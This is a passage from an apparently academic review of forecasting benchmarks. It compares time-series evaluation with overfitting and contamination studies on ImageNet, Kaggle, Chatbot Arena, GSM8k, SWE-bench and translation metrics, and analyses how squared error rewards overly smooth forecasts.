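To separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the data, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, gave every test window a predictability score. They published the work at ICML in 2026. Their method compares the past values in a window with the outcomes that followed. It first subtracts the mean from each, then breaks both into slow and fast fluctuations. For each frequency $f$ it estimates the strength of the fluctuation in the outcomes, $S_y(f)$, and the coherence, $\gamma^2(f)$. Coherence lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of that fluctuation a linear model could explain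 from the past. The unexplained parts add up to a reference error,

$$E = \Delta^2 + \sum_f S_y(f)\,\bigl(1-\gamma^2(f)\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two means, so a jump to a new level makes a window harder. Predictability is one minus $E$ divided by the variance of the outcomes, or zero if that is negative.

Feng and colleagues ran five models on eight standard datasets, leaving out Exchange. The correlation between the reference error and a model's actual error was typically about 0.8 or higher, partly because volatile outcomes and jumps in level raise both errors whether or not the coherence is informative. Models can also have errors below the reference error, although Feng and colleagues call it a lower bound for linear models. On Electricity, at a horizon of 96 steps, the reference error was 0.239, while the five models averaged 0.166. Those models had learned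 from the whole training set, whereas the reference error uses only one window at a time.

The score is still useful for sorting windows. On ETTh1, at a horizon of 96, the five models' MSEs ranged only from 0.381 to 0.391. Feng and colleagues then grouped the windows of one series by predictability. Non-linear models such as TimesNet, a convolutional network, had lower errors on the hard windows, while DLinear was competitive and sometimes best on the easy ones. In a second series, DLinear fell behind on the hardest windows. Difficulty also changed over time. In one ETTh1 series, the errors of both DLinear and PatchTST rose sharply when the predictable share of the outcomes fell.

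These scores also suggest that the standard datasets are not all easy to forecast. Predictability was 0.75 to 0.83 on Electricity, depending on the horizon, but only 0.37 to 0.42 on ETTh1 and 0.23 to 0.35 on Weather. A dataset can have a clear daily cycle and still be hard to forecast if its level drifts from week to week. Models may score alike on such data because they all capture the cycle but miss the drift.

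### Skill on periodic series is real skill

Lin and colleagues point out that many series people need to forecast far ahead, such as electricity use, traffic and sales of consumer goods, have daily or weekly cycles. A utility gains from a good estimate of next week's hourly demand even if a model with 925 parameters can produce it. A model that small also needs little computing power, so the utility can run one for every meter.

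Success on these datasets is not evidence of general forecasting ability. Lin and colleagues test SparseTSF mainly on four datasets that all have daily cycles, and they warn that it may be a poor choice for financial data or for series with very long periods.

The other mistake is to leave out classical baselines. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that papers rarely report classical models such as ARIMA on these benchmarks, and almost never report the seasonal naive forecast. Without these baselines, readers can't tell how much a complicated model adds. Saqur and colleagues want every deep-learning paper to include baselines suited to its data, such as a seasonal method for series with cycles. One reviewer of their 2025 submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, noted that classical methods have their own limits when there are many series or useful outside information. The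 area chair, who oversaw the reviews, objected that the paper ignored recent large benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval, which already scores models relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

The standard datasets had strong cycles before anyone competed on them, so they were a narrow test from the start. Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain this. Saqur and colleagues open with the law but later say that evaluation is still too poorly defined for it to apply. Competition could make the problem worse if researchers kept choosing designs that exploit stable cycles at the expense of other abilities, but the evidence in their paper doesn't show that this has happened.

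### When the pattern breaks

Saqur and colleagues want benchmarks with more structural breaks (lasting changes in how a series behaves) and more drift (gradual changes in how it behaves). If rankings stayed the same on such series, it would matter less that the current datasets are narrow.

There are reasons to expect them to change. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a one-layer linear model struggles with sudden changes, and *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) adds that linear models generally have trouble with series that have no period or several different periods. Eefsen and colleagues found that FITS, the small linear model that works with frequencies, did well on periodic series but poorly on trending or random ones. Combining it with DLinear greatly improved its results.

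Measured changes in ranking are scarcer. The naive forecast ranks last on the periodic datasets and first on Exchange, and Crossformer, which is weak on the standard datasets, did best on the simulated systems that Abdelmalak and colleagues built. But Exchange differs from the other datasets mainly in having no cycle, and the simulated systems differ mainly in how strongly their variables interact. The hard windows that Feng and colleagues identified come closest to testing the claim, because a jump in level lowers the predictability score. But noise lowers it too, and they didn't separate the two. The AR results that Saqur and colleagues present cover only the ETT datasets, so they don't test the claim either.

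A direct test would take one set of series, add breaks of known size to a copy, and run the same models on both. Any change in the models' ranking would come from the breaks.

To reward models for predicting some changes in a series' behaviour, a benchmark would need a different score as well as different data. For series whose volatility varies, such as financial returns, Saqur and colleagues recommend models like GARCH, which forecast how widely outcomes will spread. If the spread changes but the expected value doesn't, the best point forecast under MSE stays the same, so a model gets no credit for correctly predicting a turbulent week.

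## Have other machine-learning benchmarks gone the same way?

Researchers in other fields have also worried about reusing the same test data year after year. Some have collected new data to check whether the leading models still lead. The rankings stayed largely the same for image recognition benchmarks and public prediction contests. Several language-model benchmarks were less reliable, for reasons that include memorised answers, faulty questions and private trial runs.

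### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs used to test how well models name the object shown. By 2019 researchers had been testing models on the same images for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to find out how much of the models' progress was real. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, where the original images came from, choosing ones uploaded at about the same time, and had online workers check the labels under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark.

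Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Accuracy, old images | Accuracy, new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
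| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (no neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Later models' advantage was larger on the new test images than on the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. If later models had gained mainly by fitting the old images, their advantage would have shrunk on the new ones.

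Recht and colleagues think the scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. They recorded how often workers agreed that an image showed a given object. On a set made from the images with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. On the set in the table, which they built to match the old images' level of agreement, it was 11.8 points lower. Both sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs.

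A lower score on new data is therefore weak evidence that researchers have overfitted a benchmark. The order of the models and the size of their leads are more informative. But Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, neither would reveal it.

### Why the order can survive when the scores fall

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, which follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each model has a single level of skill $s$. If the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between skill and difficulty through the normal curve $\Phi$, a model's accuracy is

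$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Harder images raise $\mu$, which lowers every model's accuracy but leaves the more skilled model ahead. A single change in difficulty explains nearly all of the drop in the table. The fraction inside the brackets falls by 0.31 to 0.36 for all six models, even though their accuracies on the old images range from 35% to 83%.

The explanation holds only if models differ in one kind of skill, but forecasting models can differ in more than one. In the earlier example, a larger share of hard windows reversed the order of two models for this reason.

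Models also resemble one another, which protects their ranking from luck. Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions to a surprising degree, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting to a reused test set. If two models get the same images wrong, an unlucky choice of images hurts both. When two scores each have a variance of $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the gap between them has a variance of

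$$2v(1-\rho).$$

At a correlation of 0.9, luck moves the gap less than a third as much as it would if the scores were independent. Correlation would also shrink the lead in the earlier example of twenty equally good forecasting models, where the best model beat the average by 0.0037 through independent luck. If their luck had a correlation of 0.9 and each score varied as much as before, the lead would be only 0.0012.

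### 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, provides a cleaner test because its old and new data come from the same source. Entrants receive the test items without the answers and submit predictions for all of them. During the contest, Kaggle shows them their score on only the public part of the test data. At the end, it ranks them by their score on the rest, the private part. Since Kaggle normally assigns items to the two parts at random, a large gap between the scores suggests that entrants have fitted their models to the public part.

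Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. In the accuracy-scored contest with the most submissions (35,247), public and private accuracy rose together. Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, but even in the top tenth of the four most popular accuracy contests, the two scores differed systematically by no more than about one percentage point, and in one contest the private scores were higher.

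The contests did show some overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues found more gaps than chance would produce under a simple model, and more of them among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, and these gaps were too small to change the contests' conclusions.

Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had much larger gaps, and all five had unusual test data. One had not split its data at random. Three had only 90 to 209 items in the public or private part. The last had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so they provided much less evidence than 4,000 independent items would. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set. They studied only classification and left open whether contests to predict numerical values, as forecasting models do, are equally robust.

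### Private trial runs in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. New questions arrive every day, so a model cannot score well just by memorising a fixed test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analyses about two million of these contests, identifies a different weakness. Developers could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

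How much this raises a score is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Against an otherwise equal opponent, a model with an 11-point gain would win 51.6% of votes, and one with a 100-point gain would win 64%.

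In a real test, the Cohere researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by entering several versions and publishing the highest score. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though that gap could include a real difference in quality.

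Luck in the first votes has no effect on later ones, so the bias fades as votes arrive after release, as the organisers point out. In April the site, now called Arena, published a policy that makes a privately tested model's score preliminary until enough new votes come in (Arena, 2026). Developers may still test several versions, and Arena still sends the results only to them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had criticised the organisers' first reply for ignoring these unpublished scores, which would help outsiders judge how well a developer is doing.

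New votes cannot correct a model that has learned to suit the Arena's users. The researchers trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data. They then had a language model judge the answers to 500 difficult questions taken from the Arena:

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
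|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved greatly on the Arena's kind of question and not at all on the exam. LMArena objects that the Arena-style questions were a fixed set with no human votes, so the result doesn't measure the effect on the live ranking. It still shows that a large, real gain on one test can fail to carry over to another.

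Private trial runs matter most when the gaps between published scores are small. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six tests. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even if neither developer had tried any other versions. They also calculated that 27 related versions give a developer about the same chance of a lucky high score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the related versions are.

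### Memorised answers and faulty questions

Language models learn from internet text, which may include test questions and their answers. One way to detect this is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did so for GSM8k, then a standard set of school arithmetic problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems and checked that the two sets were comparable. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new problems were no harder.

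Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more (rank correlation about 0.6), which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. Several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard also did much worse, and Zhang and colleagues regard them as examples of Goodhart's law. The leading models of the time, however, did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so the models had learned arithmetic too.

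SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of programming skill, failed more completely in 2026. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that was not in the problem description.

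That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory. A model that remembers the original solution may know the required function name, which gives it an advantage over a model that relies on programming skill alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

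OpenAI recommended a newer and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of those problems are faulty. If only 70% are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the faulty ones, which is possible because some tests accept incomplete solutions. Models probably did get much better at programming, but the score can't show by how much.

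Nobody can fully rule out memorisation by inspecting a model. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect it. New questions, as in the arithmetic study, avoid this problem until they become public too.

### Translation scores and human judgement

The benchmarks above mostly raise doubts about whether a score carries over to new questions. Machine translation raises a different doubt, because its usual scores only approximate translation quality. BLEU, the standard measure for many years, counts the words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation of the same text, and penalises translations that are too short. A good translation that uses different words can therefore score low.

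Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automatic scores with human ratings. In 2019, the correlation was typically high across all systems, up to about 0.9 for the leading measures. But among the four best systems alone, it fell towards zero or below for 7 of 18 language pairs. This looked like a textbook Goodhart effect, in which a score can be used to tell good systems from bad ones but not to rank the best.

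Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that the evidence was weaker than it seemed, because a correlation based on four similar systems is extremely unstable. For translation from German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 with them on those ranked first to fourth. Mathur and colleagues also looked at groups of equal size all the way down the rankings and found that the scores were not consistently less reliable among better systems.

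The high correlations across all systems were misleading too, because a few very bad systems can produce them. For translation from English to German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across 22 systems, but 0.81 when the two worst were excluded. The correlation for another measure, YiSi-2, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Almost any score can identify a terrible translation, but researchers usually need to compare two good ones.

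Although BLEU remained the target, its agreement with human ratings didn't decline steadily either, and depended largely on which kinds of system took part. The correlation was low in most years from 2006 to 2012, possibly because WMT then included systems built on hand-written rules, which people rated higher than BLEU did. Those systems later became rare, and most measures agree well with human ratings of the neural systems that replaced them.

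Translation offers a more direct test of what happens when a system optimises its own score. In one method, a system produces many candidate translations and uses an automatic measure to choose the one most similar to the rest. In tests on English-to-Chinese translation, *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found that systems scored better on whichever measure they used to choose. When that measure was a neural network, scores based on word overlap always got worse. This result shows that the measures conflict, but not which one better matches human judgement.

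WMT's organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among candidates in this way. Professional annotators judged the translations for the final results, published in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi and colleagues, 2025).

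### A close relative: anomaly detection

Anomaly detection, which means finding unusual stretches in a time series, is the closest of these fields to forecasting. In 2020 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that its most popular benchmarks created an illusion of progress. A single line of code could find many of the anomalies. Some labels were wrong, and some series contained far more anomalies than is realistic. In others, the anomaly tended to come near the end, so a method could do well by guessing a point near the end.

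These faults existed before anyone competed on the datasets, so competition did not cause them. But they made small improvements hard to interpret, since a method could score higher by matching wrong labels. The standard forecasting datasets have a milder version of the first fault, since very small linear models do well on several of them.

### How forecasting benchmarks compare

Forecasting test sets look large but contain few separate stretches of time. This is how many forecasts fit into the standard test periods without overlapping:

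| Dataset | Test steps | Forecasts of 96 steps | Forecasts of 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 2,880 | 30 | 4 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 11,520 | 120 | 16 |
| Electricity | about 5,260 | 54 | 7 |
| Traffic | about 3,510 | 36 | 4 |
| Weather | about 10,540 | 109 | 14 |
| Exchange | about 1,520 | 15 | 2 |

Each forecast covers several series, from 7 in ETT to 862 in Traffic, which adds some evidence. But the series in a dataset share weather, holidays and market shocks, much as the 4,000 brain recordings came from seven brains. The guideline of 10,000 items comes from classification and doesn't apply exactly to forecasting, but these test sets probably fall well short of an equivalent.

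Averaging over datasets doesn't remove the problem. Yang and Chen show that when an average weights every test equally, the smallest tests can contribute most of the random variation. In an average of two language-model tests, one with 1,319 questions and one with 14,042, the smaller test accounted for 91% of the random variation. In forecasting, a short dataset such as Exchange could similarly affect a model's average rank.

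The outcomes in forecasting benchmarks are also public, so a researcher can calculate the test error of any number of versions and publish the best, whereas a Kaggle entrant sees only a score on hidden answers. Meta had the same freedom with its 27 versions, but in forecasting no organiser can count the attempts. New votes in the Arena correct a lucky score, but forecasting benchmarks receive no new data. Memorisation is less of a concern for models trained from scratch on the training data, but it matters for pretrained forecasting models.

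The Kaggle results show that many attempts don't necessarily ruin a benchmark. One possible reason is that researchers ignore small differences. Recht and colleagues mention the Ladder, an algorithm for running contests that announces a new best score only when it beats the old one by a clear margin. Entrants therefore can't use tiny changes in score to tune their models. A research community can get the same protection without an algorithm by paying attention only to large improvements. Forecasting research loses this protection if a reduction of 0.003 in MSE is enough to claim a new state of the art.

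The ImageNet ranking also held up because the models differed widely in accuracy. The neural networks in the study that came after AlexNet spanned about 14 percentage points. Near the top, where the gaps were a fraction of a point, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth rose to first. Recent forecasting models are often as close together as those top ImageNet models. A new test set would probably confirm that PatchTST beats Informer, but it could easily reorder the latest ten models even without overfitting.

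Another difficulty in forecasting is that new data come from a later period, in which prices, habits or equipment may have changed. New ImageNet photographs largely avoid this problem. Only a comparison over the same period, such as the one proposed earlier with readings from similar transformers, could separate the effects of such changes from overfitting.

Forecast error measures accuracy more directly than BLEU measures translation quality. A forecast has a single recorded outcome, whereas a sentence has many good translations and BLEU compares a system's output with one of them. But forecast error does not directly measure a forecast's value. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies do not test value either, because they apply the same kind of score to the old data and the new. Even accuracy measures can rank forecasting models differently, as they do translation systems. In the earlier ETTm1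 results, different methods came first on MSE and MAE.

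## What kind of forecast does squared error favour?

On the ETTm1 dataset, one method came first on MSE and another on MAE. Such a split need not be luck, because the two scores have different best forecasts. Suppose that a forecaster knows the exact distribution of an outcome $Y$ but may state only one number, $x$. The expected squared error is

$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \text{var}(Y) + (E[Y]-x)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when $x$ is the mean. With absolute error, a small increase in $x$ raises the error for every outcome below it and lowers it by the same amount for every outcome above it. Raising $x$ therefore reduces the expected error until $x$ reaches the median, where half the probability lies on each side.

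Different outcomes could follow the same past in a time series. The best forecast under MSE is the mean of their distribution, called the *conditional mean*, and the best under MAE is the median. The mean and median usually differ when the distribution is lopsided. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of a series that averages 2 but occasionally runs much higher. The best forecast is 2 under MSE, 1.68 under MAE, and 0.69 under the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome. Kolassa put the general conclusion in the title of a commentary on the M4 competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020).

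Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how badly this can distort a comparison. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value with a long-run average of 1 and scored three forecasters. The statistician knows how the simulation works and forecasts the conditional mean each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | Average error as a share of the forecast |
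|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Each forecaster wins on one score. The statistician loses on MAE only because she stated the mean. With the conditional median, which is 0.455 times the mean here, her MAE would have been 0.86. Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a score that fits it. Benchmarks for long-horizon forecasting announce their scores, but they apply both MSE and MAE to the same forecast, and no single number can be best on both if the mean and median differ.

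In practice the choice of error measure often matters less than in this simulation. In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, which Hewamalage and colleagues cite, Koutsandreas and colleagues found only small differences in how error measures ranked methods. MSE and MAE also share a bias towards smooth forecasts, so agreement between them doesn't show that a forecast varies as much as the real series.

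### Why the best forecast is too smooth

Suppose that the outcomes have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A forecast also has a mean of zero, a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $r$ with the outcomes. Expanding the square gives

$$\text{MSE} = 1 + s^2 - 2rs = (1-r^2) + (s-r)^2.$$

For a given correlation $r$ between forecasts and outcomes, squared error is lowest when $s$, the ratio of the forecasts' standard deviation to the outcomes', equals $r$. If a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, they score best when they vary 60% as much as the outcomes do. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives this result to explain why weather models trained on squared error produce blurred maps.

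The cost of realistic variability ($s = 1$) depends on how predictable the series is:

| Correlation $r$ | MSE of damped forecast ($s = r$) | MSE with realistic variability ($s = 1$) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 54% |

A constant forecast of zero has an MSE of 1. When the correlation is below 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability does worse than that constant, even though it contains some information about the future. Correlation usually falls as the horizon grows, so the forecast with the lowest MSE flattens towards the average. Switching to MAE doesn't help if the outcomes and forecasts follow normal distributions, because MAE is then proportional to the square root of the MSE and is lowest at the same $s$.

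Hydrologists encountered this problem before deep learning. In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (2009), Gupta, Kling and colleagues took a model that estimates a river's flow from the weather and fitted it to 49 Austrian river basins twice, once by minimising squared error and once with a score that combines correlation, variability and average flow. The model's variability came within 10% of the real river's in only 18% of the basins with squared error, and in all of them with the other score.

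On one river, the Pitten, the second fit had a slightly better correlation, more realistic variability and a more accurate average flow, but its squared error was about 5% higher. Under the formula, the error rose because the correlation barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87, while the ratio of the model's variability to the river's rose from 0.90 to 1.00, further from the value that minimises squared error.

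### The trade-off between accuracy and realism

Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, prove that the conflict does not depend on the type of model. Write $X$ for the past that a model sees and $Y$ for the outcome at some later step. The variance of the outcomes has two parts:

$$\text{var}(Y) = \text{var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\text{var}(Y \mid X)].$$

The variance of the outcomes is the sum of two parts. The first is how much the conditional mean varies from one past to another, and the second is the average variance of the outcomes that could follow the same past. The forecast with the lowest MSE is the conditional mean, so its variance is the first part alone. If the future is at all uncertain, the second part is positive, and the forecasts vary less than the outcomes. A deterministic forecast, which gives one fixed answer for each past, therefore cannot both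 minimise MSE and have the same distribution as the outcomes. More data or a larger network cannot remove this conflict unless they reveal information that makes the future less uncertain.

Squared error favours the conditional mean over a value drawn at random from the correct distribution of outcomes. Forecasts made by random draws would have realistic variability, but their MSE would be double that of the conditional mean.

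To measure realism, Green and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. One sorts the forecasts by size, sorts the outcomes by size, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and averages the absolute differences. The distance is zero when the two sets of values have the same distribution. Calculating it for normal distributions, when the conditional mean has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, shows what it can and cannot detect:

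| Forecast | MSE | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the overall average | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Conditional mean | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Conditional mean, scaled up to realistic variability | 0.80 | 0 |
| Random draw from the outcomes that could follow | 1.28 | 0 |
| Random noise unrelated to the past | 2.00 | 0 |

This measure ignores which forecast belongs to which outcome, so the last three forecasts score as equally realistic, although the first of the three is informative and the last is worthless. Green and colleagues accept this limitation and treat the measure as a minimum standard, since a forecast that fails it will also fail any stricter test of whether the distributions match.

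They first tested the idea on a simulated system whose uncertainty they could measure directly. At 20 steps ahead, uncertainty accounted for 5% of the variance of the outcomes, and models with low MSE also had realistic variability. At 200 steps it accounted for 87%, and some models were accurate but too smooth, while others were more realistic but less accurate.

They then took seven series from each of nine real datasets, including ETTh1, Electricity, Weather and Exchange, and compared models at every horizon from 1 to 200 steps. In each of the 12,600 comparisons, they found the model with the lowest MSE and looked for more realistic models whose MSE was no more than 5% higher. The median improvement in Wasserstein distance was 17.3%.

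The percentage gain in realism exceeded the percentage loss in MSE in a median of only 30.6% of cases, so in most cases there was no worthwhile trade among these candidates. The median gain must cover only cases in which a more realistic near-tie existed. On Weather, for example, the median gain was 22.6%, but the gain exceeded the loss in only 38.4% of cases. If the median covered all the cases, at least half would have had a gain of 22.6% or more for a loss of at most 5%, and the gain would have exceeded the loss in all of those.

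The models were also simple, and they received only the last 20 values. On hourly data that is less than a day, so some of the apparent uncertainty was a daily cycle that the input did not fully cover. Two further checks make the result more convincing. With a stronger set of models that included PatchTST and N-BEATS, median gains ranged from 8.8% to 17.1% across datasets, and the gain exceeded 5% in 67% to 94% of cases. With Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model from Amazon that received 512 past values, the success rate ranged from 32% on Exchange to 92% on Beijing air-quality readings.

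The trade-off between MSE and realism also depends on how a model produces its forecast. A *direct* model, such as Informer, predicts the whole horizon at once, while a *recursive* one, such as the classical AR model, uses each prediction to make the next. On average across the datasets, direct point forecasts had the lowest MSE in 60% of cases but the best realism in only 6%. Recursive point forecasts had the lowest MSE in 19% and the best realism in 39%. Ranking models by MSE therefore favours direct models, partly because their forecasts are smoother.

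### Choosing among near-ties

Green and colleagues don't want to abandon MSE. They recommend the following rule:

1. Find the model with the lowest MSE on the validation data.
2. Keep every model whose MSE is within a chosen tolerance of it, such as 5%.
3. Choose the most realistic of these by Wasserstein distance.
4. If the forecasts are probabilistic, reject any model whose intervals contain the outcome clearly less often than they should, or are needlessly wide.

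The tolerance should be close to zero if small differences in accuracy affect costs. It can be larger if planners want to simulate plausible futures or test how a system performs under stress.

Tolerating a small rise in MSE can allow a much larger rise in the variability $s$, because MSE barely changes with $s$ near its minimum. At a correlation of 0.6, a 1% rise in MSE allows $s$ to increase from 0.60 to 0.68, which closes a fifth of the gap to realistic variability. A 5% rise allows an $s$ of 0.78, which closes almost half of the gap.

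The same calculation shows a weakness in the rule. A developer could get the second improvement without adding any information about the future, by multiplying each forecast's distance from the average by 1.3. This may still help a planner who needs realistic swings, but it is not evidence of a better model. The tolerance does limit how much a developer can exaggerate the swings. For probabilistic forecasts, Green and colleagues checked whether the more realistic models simply had wider intervals. The intervals were typically 26% wider on Exchange, but their typical width hardly changed on the other datasets checked.

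The rule would often change the usual way of picking a winner from published benchmark tables. In Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto's ETTm1 results, all three methods are within 5% of the lowest MSE at horizons of 96, 192 and 336 steps, so the choice there would depend entirely on realism, which the table doesn't report. The rule would exclude a method only at 720 steps, where method B's MSE is 6% above the lowest.

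### Does squared error reward copying noise?

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto make the opposite criticism of error scores. They warn that a model that closely follows noisy observations may look better in benchmark tables than one that captures the broad trend, turning forecasting into curve fitting. Overfitting can lower the error on training data, but benchmarks score models on test data.

Suppose that each outcome is a predictable value plus noise $\varepsilon$, and that a model forecasts the predictable value plus fluctuations $u$ of its own. The model has no information about the noise, so $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, and both average zero. The expected squared error is then

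$$\text{var}(\varepsilon) + \text{var}(u).$$

Adding fluctuations always increases the expected error, and a forecast without them scores best. On unseen data, squared error rewards leaving noise out.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto give the example of a test window with a few isolated outliers. A model that smooths over them has a higher error than one that matches them exactly, even though the smooth forecast may represent the series better. But if the outliers are unpredictable, no model can match them except by luck. All smooth forecasts miss them by about the same amount, and a model that inserts spikes at random will usually miss the real ones and add false ones. If a model can predict the spikes, they are not noise, and the model should score better for predicting them.

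Scores that reward realistic variability can favour forecasts with larger squared errors. In *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) fitted a linear model using the combined score that Gupta and colleagues proposed. They prove that no fit can be best on both that score and squared error. Fitting with the combined score stretches the ordinary least-squares forecasts until their variance equals that of the observed data. In their simulation, the outcomes had a variance of 4.36 and the ordinary forecasts 0.36. Stretching raised the forecasts' variance to 4.36 but left their correlation with the outcomes at 0.29. These figures imply that the MSE rose from about 4.0 to 6.2, which is worse than always forecasting the average. Even when the inputs are uncorrelated with the outcomes, the combined score favours large, meaningless fluctuations over a constant forecast.

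The charge is partly right. Once researchers choose a model by its test score, $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are no longer independent, so the formula no longer applies. The winning model may in effect have copied noise through selection rather than training.

Contests can give entrants a reason to submit more variable forecasts. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, points out that entrants who care only about reaching the top ten lose nothing by finishing 50th instead of 20th. A more variable forecast has a worse expected score but a better chance of an exceptionally good one, so it can be the better choice for them. He credits the observation to Ma and Fildes and thinks entrants usually take this gamble without realising it.

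Squared error can also give irregular events more weight than a user would. *Temporal Variational Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) examines why errors on the Electricity dataset rise sharply at long horizons. As the horizon grew, the median absolute error stayed fairly stable and MAE rose only moderately, but a small number of extreme misses made MSE jump at 720 steps. An analyst interested in the general trend might reasonably care more about the typical error.

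### When the mean is the right answer

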